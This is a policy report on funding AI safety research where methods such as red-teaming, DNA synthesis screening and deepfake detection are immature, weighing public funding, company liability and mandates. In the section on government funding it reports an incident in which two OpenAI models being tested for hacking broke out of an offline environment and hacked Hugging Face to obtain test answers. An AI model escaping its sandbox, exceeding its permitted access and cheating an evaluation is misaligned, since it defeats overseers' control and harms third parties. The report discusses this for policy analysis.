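# Public funding of AI safety research where industry lacks mature methods

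## What the methods are, and who pays for research on them

AI safety research is work to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm through error, misuse, or the pursuit of goals its makers never intended. Companies that build AI, charitable foundations, and governments each pay for some of it. How to divide the cost is a practical question where officials and companies already depend on safety measures that do not yet work reliably, such as testing AI models by attacking them, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and detecting AI-generated content.

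### The three methods

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Testers might try to talk a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack so that the developer can fix the weakness before a criminal finds it. The practice borrows from computer security, where firms have long hired people to break into their own networks. Researchers do not agree on how wide AI red-teaming should range, how to run it or how to judge the result, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". The public therefore learns very little about what a company did when it announces that it has red-teamed a model.

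Synthesis screening is meant to stop people from ordering the pieces of a dangerous virus, or the gene for a toxin, from companies that make custom DNA and RNA for laboratories. The seller compares each order with a database of known sequences of concern and checks the customer more closely if something matches. This works well for known threats. But AI design tools can now produce a protein that does the job of a natural toxin while sharing little of its sequence, and Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond sequence similarity* that current systems may not flag an order for one. They want screening that predicts what a sequence does, which does not yet exist in any general form. Methods for assessing screening are also underdeveloped. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) advised the US government that outside assessment should for now focus on the sequence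 check, which several organisations were still developing the ability to assess. It wanted the government to support work on measurable standards for every other element of screening.

Content detection means examining text, images, audio or video to judge whether AI made or altered them. The British government is testing such tools on problems that include impersonation, fraud and sexual images made without the subject's consent. A related technique, provenance marking, attaches a watermark or signed record to content when it is made. This helps only if the maker cooperates, so detection is still needed for other content. Current detectors mostly fail on material from recent AI generators. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve image detectors on 10,000 recent real and fake pictures. None caught more than 13.5% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 5% of the real ones.

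### What makes a method immature

In this report, a method is immature if it has no agreed procedure, no measurement validated against real outcomes, or no known error rates in practice.

Red-teaming lacks an agreed procedure, so two competent teams given the same job could do quite different things and get answers they can't compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison of two ways of getting a chatbot to comply with requests it ought to refuse. The newer attack reportedly succeeded 89% of the time and the older one 31%. But the newer attack was counted as a success if any one of 392 responses got through, while the older attack had only one response to succeed with. An attack that works one time in a hundred would score about 98% if it were given 392 tries. Because the two figures measure different things,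 they don't show which attack is better.

The next test is whether a good score means anything outside the laboratory. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, in *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, divides this into two requirements: an evaluation should measure the property it claims to measure (construct validity), and it should predict how the system behaves once people are using it (predictive validity). Content detection provides an example of poor predictive validity. Two leading video detectors scored 94.3 and 92.3 on an established benchmark, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the newer videos of *DF26* (2026), they scored 49.8 and 63.1. *VendorBench-100* (2026), reviewing earlier trials on real-world material, calls the evidence "consistently discouraging". In one of those trials, commercial products fell well short of their vendors' advertised accuracy.

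Known error rates are the most obvious requirement and perhaps the most neglected. Any method that sorts the dangerous from the harmless will miss some dangerous cases and raise some false alarms, and a user needs to know both rates under real conditions. Suppose one in every 100 images on a website is fake. Out of 10,000 images, the best performer in *LAION-Mobile* would catch 13 or 14 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about 97% of its warnings would be mistaken. Red-teaming has the same problem, though it is less visible, because a person or an AI model has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and often it is a model. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On one system the grader more often misses successful attacks, and on the other it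 more often counts failed attacks as successes, so the first appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%. Studies rarely report how often the grader errs on each system.

Screening for known pathogens comes closest to passing all three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had developers run six screening tools on 999 short DNA sequences without giving them the answers. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, found that every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. Disagreements with NIST were mostly over what counts as dangerous. The test set deliberately left out ambiguous cases, though, and the results do not carry over to toxins redesigned by software, so screening can be fairly mature for known pathogens and still immature for redesigned toxins.

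### Unpaid work and hard problems

A method can be immature because nobody has paid for the work, or because the science is hard. The two call for different remedies.

DNA screening provides an example of each. In 2023 *Safety by design*, an article on biosecurity in synthetic genomics, reported that the price of DNA had fallen but the cost of screening had not. No country then required screening by law, so firms that screened properly were at a disadvantage to those that did not. The same article noted that no standard performance benchmark for screening software was broadly available. Building one required staff time, access to the right databases and an organisation that every toolmaker would deal with, but no scientific breakthrough, and within about two years NIST had a test set. A gap like that closes when somebody funds the work, or when a legal duty gives companies a reason to fund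 it themselves.

In 2024, *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* described the tools for predicting biological function as nascent. Two years later, Abel and colleagues think that narrow versions, such as a model trained to recognise one family of toxins, are achievable with current methods, but they call it an open empirical question how far prediction will extend beyond known families. The field also still needs rules on which functions to flag, benchmarks for proteins unlike anything in nature, and much more experimental data. Funding can pay for attempts to solve this problem but cannot guarantee a result. A law cannot guarantee one either, because requiring the use of a method that does not work produces paperwork or puts a bad method into wide use.

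Most real cases are mixed, including red-teaming. Counting attack successes in the same way across studies would take red-teamers little more than some discipline. Knowing whether a model that behaves well in tests will do so in a new setting is much harder because, as Schmidt Sciences puts it, building frontier AI "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Anyone proposing to fund "red-teaming research" needs to say which of these problems they mean.

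### How the methods came to be expected

In July 2023 the White House announced promises by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and "robust technical mechanisms" such as watermarks to tell users when content comes from AI. The longer text behind the fact sheet used the term red-teaming, and WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes the areas red-teaming was to cover, including misuse, societal risks, and biological and cyber threats. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

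The pledge on AI content was openly a promise to find a method. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) reproduces the wording, in which the companies agreed to work with standards bodies "towards developing a technical framework" for distinguishing AI-made audio and images from other content. Almost any exercise would have satisfied the red-teaming pledge, because there was no agreed procedure, though it looked safer because many of the companies already did something under that name. The promises were to hold until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

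Their replacements are also voluntary. One is an August 2026 framework for government review of frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The other is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which six companies signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as leaving the industry largely to police itself. Expectations are still ahead of the methods for meeting them. Under the timetable in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for setting minimum standards for their internal controls.

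DNA screening developed differently. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and industry turned it into its own standard. A presidential order made screening a condition of federal funding in 2023, and another reversed that in 2025. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces this history. The 2025 order also called for a revised or replacement framework, but none had appeared by May 2026, according to *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the leader of one DNA company describes the current arrangement as good behaviour that responsible firms have asked of one another. NIST's comparison of the screening tools came fifteen years after the 2010 guidance.

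### Who pays, and how

Companies pay for safety research mainly by employing the people who do it. The six people who wrote the paper on attack success rates, for example, all worked at Microsoft or its research arm. Foundations mostly fund researchers they don't employ. Schmidt Sciences has published a research agenda for 2026, which lists the science of evaluation among its priorities, and has invited proposals on it. Governments have more ways to spend, five of which recur in the debate.

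- An in-house institute puts researchers on the state's own payroll. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from November 2023, tests the most advanced models before and after release and, in *Our Research Agenda*, gives priority to solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver.
- Open grants let outside researchers propose the work within a broad field. The US National Science Foundation announced $140 million in 2023 for seven new AI research institutes.
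- A directed programme starts from a problem that the agency has chosen. On a small scale, NIST gave EBRC a grant to hold seven workshops on tools and standards for DNA screening.
- A prize or challenge sets a task and rewards or promotes the best entries. Britain's 2024 Deepfake Detection Challenge offered entrants about two million real and synthetic items to train on and drew 17 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge*.
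- Measurement and standards work produces the yardstick and leaves the tools to others. The British government is building a common framework for evaluating deepfake detectors, which it announced in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* and has not yet finished.

These routes divide risk differently. A grant pays for the attempt, so the funder loses the money if the idea fails. In a challenge the entrants usually bear that loss, which suits a firm with a nearly finished product but is a poor fit for a university group working on a ten-year problem. The routes also overlap a good deal in practice. *Beyond sequence similarity* had 21 authors, who came from NIST, a national weapons laboratory, Microsoft, universities, non-profit groups and companies that sell DNA or screening software. The dispute is over who should pay most of the cost and who should decide what to work on.

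### Three positions

One position is that governments should pay, because a validated test or shared benchmark helps everyone, including those who contributed nothing, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to produce it. A second is that AI companies should do the research or pay for it, because they profit from the systems while other people bear much of the risk. A third is that companies, foundations and other private bodies should do most of the work, and the state should do only a few tasks that private bodies do badly, such as measurement.

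Advocates of these positions can agree that the methods are immature. They disagree about how much of the research would happen without public money and whether anyone should trust a company's findings about its own product. They also disagree about who is better at picking problems worth solving, and whether a public programme can move fast enough for its results to apply to the AI systems in use by then.

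## The case for government funding

Advocates of government funding argue that AI companies will not develop safety methods fast enough on their own, however rich or well-meaning they are. Aaron Dorshow made this case in August 2026 in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, after an incident that OpenAI announced on 21 July. Two OpenAI models were being tested on their hacking ability in an environment with no internet access. They broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to try to get the test answers. Nobody had told them to do this, and engineers could not fix the behavior by correcting a faulty line of code.

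Dorshow calls the missing knowledge "assurance science", which includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), resistance to attack, and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). He describes it as a collective good that the market will not supply at the pace needed. Competition, geopolitics and executives' personal rivalries push companies to invest in more capable models, and the research is so difficult that even a willing company makes slow progress. Foundations have tried to help, but he considers their funding and scope too limited. He wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act and fund research programmes. He cites the Human Genome Project as an example of publicly funded work that later breakthroughs could build on.

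In its memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, the Federation of American Scientists, another advocacy group, is more specific about where the market falls short. It expects companies to fix failures that drive away customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but it expects gaps in three other areas. Understanding the unexpected abilities of larger models takes expensive basic research with little immediate return. Protecting AI systems against foreign states takes years of work, which companies may fail to coordinate. When many AI agents interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is liable. The Federation mainly proposes a research consortium led by two federal agencies. The government would pay for staff and set the direction, companies would contribute model access, computing credits and engineers, and universities would supply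 researchers. Companies would keep full commercial rights to the results.

The proposed sums are modest compared with private investment in AI, which exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The Federation's proposed fellowship for early-career researchers would cost about $40 million a year. The Federation also suggests that agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money into assurance and security. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so 5–10% would be about $165 million to $330 million.

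In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) argued for adding a few hundred million dollars to a field that already has so much money. Speaking for the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, he told a congressional hearing to consider the kinds of research that private money pays for as well as the amount. Companies spend less time on understanding how models reach decisions than on finding commercial uses for them. He added that governance is "downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that a regulator can only set standards that somebody knows how to meet.

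### Why companies underfund knowledge

The economic argument is much older than the AI industry. The economist Richard Nelson made it in 1959 in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A company pays for research when it expects to earn more from the results than the research costs. But basic research often proves useful in unexpected areas, perhaps in an industry the company has nothing to do with. A company that counts only its own benefit will therefore turn down projects that are worth doing for society as a whole. Nelson expected firms with a broad range of products to do more basic research because they had more chances to use the results.

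*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave three reasons why a competitive market would invest too little in research. Research is risky, and fully insuring researchers against failure would leave them little reason to succeed. Inventors can keep only part of the value of a discovery, because using it tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to other firms. Knowledge also costs about the same to produce for one user as for a thousand, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes people who could have benefited at almost no extra cost.

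Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. A start-up with a new way around a chatbot's safeguards would have this problem when selling it to a developer, since a convincing demonstration gives away much of the attack. Patents and secrecy help inventors get paid, but only by stopping other people from using the invention. For safety methods, that can do more harm than good. If only one DNA synthesis company can use the best screening tool, orders placed with the others get a weaker check.

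Arrow concluded that research needs funding from government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". A foundation would meet that description, so his argument supports non-commercial funding in general. The case for government in particular also depends on Dorshow's claim that foundations are too small for the job.

Arrow's argument still holds even though AI companies already do some safety research. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of government support for computing, answered the same objection by explaining that economists claim only that companies would do too little basic research without public support, not that they would stop. Arrow admitted that a government would struggle to decide how much to spend, and thought the best it could do was to raise or lower the budget according to past returns. He also passed on a warning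 from his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments tend to avoid risky projects and to centralise too much.

Nelson later came to think that the argument he and Arrow had made was incomplete. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he objected to explaining universities and public laboratories purely as a response to market failure, because the fact that companies do a job badly is little evidence of how another institution would do it. He still believed that basic findings should stay open to everyone, because technology advances through many people trying competing ideas. But he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent them.

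### Four arguments that need separating

Advocates often conflate four reasons why a company might do too little safety research. Each could hold without the others, and they call for different remedies.

If one developer spends millions measuring how often automated graders misjudge attacks and publishes the result, its competitors can use it for free. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) describes the same free-riding among countries. The remedy is to make the beneficiaries share the cost, and grants are only one way to do that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research, because the costs come upfront and the benefits spill over to others. As an alternative, it suggests legally requiring AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer they own together, which would in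 effect push them into a joint venture on safety research.

A company may also spend too little on safety because the harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. This would be true even if copying were impossible. When a DNA company ships part of a dangerous virus, most of the people at risk were never its customers. The Federation's worry about interacting AI agents is similar, since a company has little reason to prevent damage that nobody can trace to it. Developers do feel some of the harm through prices. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. People outside these transactions have no such way to pay for safety. The direct remedy is to charge the company for the harm through fines, liability or a tax, and public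 research funding is a substitute. In the same economic model, audits and fines raise safety investment at no cost to taxpayers, but they cut profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but taxpayers fund them.

Credibility is a separate problem, because a company could spend generously on testing its own models and still not be believed. Watney told Congress that developers can pick the benchmarks, or the way of running them, that make their models look best. A tester whose income does not depend on the result would remedy this. Watney pointed to NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, a public leaderboard on which facial recognition suppliers compete. Running such a test can cost far less than inventing the technology it measures, so this argument supports a public testing body more than a large research budget. The Federation's consortium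 would add less credibility, because its researchers would depend on the companies for access to the models.

Dorshow's case relies heavily on the claim that the research is too hard or too slow for a company. Difficulty alone doesn't keep companies away. Building frontier AI is extremely hard, yet it attracts enormous private investment because success is profitable. The argument works where the payoff is distant or uncertain, since companies under commercial pressure tend to move researchers to work that will improve the next product. Arrow thought large corporations could cope with such risks better than small ones by running many projects at once, so the argument is stronger for a small firm that sells DNA or deepfake detection than for OpenAI or Google, which are very large. Public money can support slow research and a variety of approaches. In a field where little is known, Arrow advised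 starting with many different lines of study and dropping the less promising ones as evidence came in.

### When companies could pay together

Suppose a new method for testing AI models would cost $30 million to develop and would save six developers $8 million each and the public $200 million. No developer will pay for it alone, because that would mean spending $30 million to save $8 million. But if the six form a consortium and pay $5 million each, every member comes out $3 million ahead, and the public saves $200 million without contributing anything.

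The consortium might still never form. Four members would be enough to make it worthwhile, since they would gain $32 million between them, so two developers could stay out and use the published results free. If every developer hopes to be one of those two, none will join. A government could solve this quite cheaply by organising the consortium or requiring every developer to join. A $30 million grant would also get the work done, but taxpayers would be paying for something the companies could have afforded.

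If each developer instead gained only $3 million, the six together would gain $18 million, less than the $30 million cost, so the project would not be worthwhile for them even if they coordinated. It would still be well worth doing, because the total benefit is $218 million. In this case, public money can determine whether the research happens. If the companies contributed the $18 million the method was worth to them, the government would need to cover only the remaining $12 million. Liability could also make the project worthwhile for the developers, by shifting at least $12 million of the public's losses onto them.

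Uncertainty strengthens the case for public money. With the original gains of $8 million per developer but only a one-in-five chance of success, the six developers' combined expected gain drops to $9.6 million, so even a well-run consortium would refuse to fund the project. Including the public's share, the expected gain is $49.6 million, which still justifies the $30 million cost. If the method were instead certain to work and worth $35 million to each developer, all six might pay for it separately and keep it secret, spending $180 million on work that needed doing once. The National Research Council describes this sort of duplication in commercial research races. The public also might not believe any of the six sets of results, since a larger private gain doesn't make a company's test of itself more credible.

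Neither Dorshow nor the Federation estimates what better methods would be worth to the companies. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether a government should fund the research or get the companies to fund it jointly.

### How much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work out how much a society should spend on the most extreme danger, that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats this like any other risk of death. A typical person has a fixed income and divides it between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of several years, the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. The best amount to spend is the point where one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it could buy. Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

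s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times the average American's consumption of $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

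Jones then builds a fuller version. Its baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years if nobody acts, and it gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This result changes considerably under different assumptions.

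| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from set ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The zeros came mostly from runs where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

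These percentages look too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years uses about 1.6 years' income, or roughly $88,000 a person at $56,000 a year. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures spending in units of ten years' income but the value of life in units of one year's income. If both are measured in ten-year units, the value of life falls by a factor of ten and the baseline supports no spending. The rough calculation then gives about 0.2% of GDP instead of 1.8%.

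The case for spending heavily then depends on a higher risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model would still be about 8% of GDP. Even 0.2% of GDP would be around $50 billion a year in the United States, many times what the federal government spends on all non-defence AI research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year if that removed the danger completely, even using the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

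Models like these are not much help in deciding whether to fund a $30 million testing project, because that decision depends on whether the particular project will work. They also have little bearing on deepfake detection, which few people would defend as a way to prevent extinction. Jones does not say who should pay, but he writes that the AI companies' actions have huge externalities and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Under that arrangement, the state would choose the research and the industry would bear much of the cost.

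Money may not be the tightest limit on safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51%. Those figures depend on assumptions about the risk, but computing power is a real constraint. A university with a government grant may still lack the models and computing power that the work needs, which is why the Federation wants companies to contribute both.

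### How well the public-good label fits

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily keep from those who haven't paid. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist and colleagues contrast public goods with club goods, such as satellite networks, which many can share but whose owners can shut people out. Knowledge about safety meets the first condition, since one company's use of a testing method doesn't limit anyone else's. It is less certain that such knowledge is hard to keep from those who haven't paid.

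Companies can keep many safety tools to themselves. A developer can keep its collection of successful attacks on its own servers. A screening firm can license its software and its database of dangerous sequences, and a detection firm can check customers' images without letting them see the detector. This secrecy can be good for safety, because publishing a working attack or the details of a detector may help the people the tools are meant to stop. These tools are club goods, which a company can charge for, but the protection they give is harder to restrict to paying customers. When a DNA synthesis company screens its orders properly, everyone is safer.

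The label best fits what immature methods lack, such as agreed procedures and shared benchmarks. The National Research Council observed that a technical standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A firm that has one therefore wants to give it away, but no single firm may find it worth paying to design. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same argument about tests for frontier AI and adds that these tests become outdated as models improve. They need constant renewal, which makes them more expensive just as more comes to depend on them.

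The kind of public good a method provides also matters. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish problems where a single breakthrough would serve everyone from problems where the weakest participant sets the level of safety. DNA screening involves both kinds. A reliable way of predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does would need to be invented only once, which favours putting a lot of money into a few good attempts. But a customer turned away by one company can try another that does not screen, and more research won't prevent this unless the other company adopts the results.

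The same authors warn that safety research and capability research are often hard to separate. They say a government could support work such as testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content and plans for responding to incidents without making AI more powerful. Research on alignment and reliability is harder to separate from capability research, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of that work themselves, and a government that funds it and publishes the results may speed up the development of the systems it is worried about. The overlap also allows what the authors call "safety-washing", in which a developer presents ordinary product improvement as safety work, so a public funder would have to be able to distinguish the two.

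Blomquist and colleagues also object to the label on political grounds. Safety rules written by richer countries may slow development in countries that mostly use AI made elsewhere. Companies may invest less if they expect to have to share the safety advances they pay for. And describing safety as a responsibility of all humanity can weaken the pressure on the few companies and governments that build the most powerful systems and are best placed to make them safer.

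## The case for making AI companies do the work or pay for it

A few companies build the most capable AI systems and stand to profit from them. On this view, they should also pay to make those systems safe, including for research when nobody yet knows how. Public funding would shift that cost to taxpayers, most of whom had no say in whether to take the risk.

### Why companies should pay

The fairness argument rests on the polluter-pays principle from environmental policy. A factory that pollutes a river should pay to prevent or clean up the damage, because otherwise the people downstream bear the cost while the owners keep the profit. Governments accepted part of this reasoning for AI at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, where they recognised that developers of the most advanced systems have a responsibility to ensure those systems are safe, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). The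 industry has also already received substantial public support. Today's AI builds on decades of government-funded research, as Ramzanali points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025, though that figure covers all of their business.

The fairness argument is strongest for red-teaming, where the polluter is easiest to identify. A developer whose chatbot helps with a cyberattack is an obvious candidate. The danger of a redesigned toxin comes partly from the software that designed it, which might be a free tool from a university, partly from the company that sells the DNA, and mostly from the customer who wants a weapon. The person most to blame for a deepfake is usually the one who made it, who is also the hardest to collect payment from.

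Companies are also well equipped to do the work. They have access to their models before anyone else, they employ the engineers who built them, and they have far more computing power than a university. They can also redirect that power quickly. In a stock market filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. But these advantages apply mainly to testing AI models. An AI developer has no obvious advantage in deciding which DNA sequences are dangerous. Expertise also does not solve the credibility problem.

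The third argument is that a company will pay for a method once it becomes expensive to be without one. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices. Those owners had good reason to pay, since an exploding boiler would wreck their own premises. An AI developer has less reason to pay when the damage falls on strangers, so supporters of this view want legislation.

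### Liability and a duty to test

The law could make companies pay in several ways, which differ in who chooses the research and what a court or official has to check.

| Policy | Who chooses the research | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | The company | Whether its AI caused the harm |
| Legal duty to test | The company, within the rules | Whether it tested properly, or whether the product meets a standard |
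| Required share of research spending | The company | Which of its work counts as safety research |
| Levy | A fund or public agency | How much the company spends or earns |

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens and lets it decide how to avoid that harm, for example by inventing a better test or by not releasing the model. Under strict liability, a court would not have to judge the company's methods, because the company would owe damages however careful it had been. Under negligence rules, the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, which is hard when there is no accepted practice to compare the company's methods with.

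Liability is a weak incentive when the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Take a company worth $50 billion whose model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. Removing that risk would be worth $1 billion a year to society. But the company can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its expected loss is $50 million a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. It may also avoid research that could later serve as evidence against it.

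Insurance could make companies act sooner if insurers charged less to those that passed a credible outside assessment. Koivula and Tlaie support this but expect it to be difficult, because AI could cause harm globally, whereas car insurers cover more local risks. They think insurers will create the right incentives only if the law clearly assigns responsibility for harm.

A duty to test applies before anything goes wrong. A law could require an activity, such as red-teaming every model before release, or a result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers. Activities are easy to require, but companies can easily fake them. Requiring a result lets companies choose how to achieve it, and a legislature can even require a result that no existing product achieves.

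### How the law forced carmakers to clean up exhaust

Technology forcing means setting a standard that companies cannot meet with existing technology, to make them bear costs their products impose on others (Gerard and Lave, *Experiments in technology forcing*, 2007). The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, with 1975 as the main deadline. When Congress passed the law, it was not clear how anyone would achieve these cuts, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers could use any technology they liked.

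Congress also let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for a year if carmakers were unable to meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency assessed the technology itself and held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. General Motors warned that having to fit catalytic converters to all its 1975 models could conceivably cause a "complete stoppage of the entire production", in a statement quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

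The government postponed the full 90% cut, but production did not stop. In 1975 carmakers introduced a converter that cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions, and in 1981 one that also cut nitrogen oxides. The fuel industry also had to change, because lead ruins the catalyst. From 1974 the EPA required unleaded petrol for new cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* explains. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog* (2026).

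The law seems to have caused much of the invention. Patent activity in emissions control surged each time the standards tightened, according to Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018). But firms outside the car industry, led by catalyst manufacturers, developed the core technology of the later catalytic converter. The carmakers had the legal duty and knew the most about cars, but the duty worked largely by creating a market for their suppliers. An AI developer required to pass a test might likewise buy the method from a specialist.

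Technology forcing can also fail. California had to scale back its 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles when carmakers could not build them at a reasonable price. Gerard and Lave compared the exhaust limits with a 1969 federal airbag mandate and concluded that how regulators implement such a policy strongly affects which technologies emerge and how widely they spread.

### What carries over to AI safety

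Congress didn't know how to clean car exhaust, but inspectors could enforce its limits by running a car through a fixed test and measuring what came out of the tailpipe, without knowing how the converter worked. AI safety often lacks a reliable measurement of this kind.

DNA screening for known threats comes closest to the tailpipe test. A law could require screening tools to catch a certain percentage of the dangerous sequences in NIST's test set. Every tool already caught at least 95%, so the law would force improvement only if it set a higher target or used a harder test. Nobody could yet write a similar rule for toxins redesigned by software, because the field has not agreed which functions to flag.

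A law on deepfake detectors could set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. Choosing which fakes to test them on is difficult, because a good score on old fakes is a poor predictor of performance on new ones. A regulator would have to keep collecting new fakes and hiding them from the companies, which is itself a research programme.

Red-teaming is the hardest case, because a careless test can make a model look safer. A company that makes ten attempts to break its chatbot will probably find fewer weaknesses than one that makes 10,000. If the law limited the number of successful attacks, the first company would score better. The regulator would need to specify which attacks to use, how many attempts to make and how to grade them. These are most of the questions that researchers have yet to settle.

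Some other conditions apply better to AI. There are only a few frontier developers, as there were only a few big American carmakers, and they would lose a lot of revenue if they could not sell their models. DNA companies have less money to spare, and their customers may be able to order from a country with weaker rules. AI regulators would also need a safety valve like the EPA's, and enough expertise to judge a company's claim that a target is impossible. That expertise costs public money even when companies pay for the technology. A missed deadline also matters more if the danger is a catastrophe rather than a few more years of smog.

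Opponents of requiring companies to use immature methods can reply that nobody can enforce the requirement until someone can tell good use from bad. If a law required red-teaming, a company could hire two people for a weekend and claim to have complied. This objection to requiring an activity is serious, and it also applies to requiring a result that nobody can measure. It has less force against rules about money, because an official can check what a company has spent without knowing whether its tests are any good.

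### A required share of research spending

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors made a non-binding appeal to major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They described this share as comparable to what the companies and funders spent on making AI more capable.

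That year OpenAI also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later and both of its leaders resigned, according to *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

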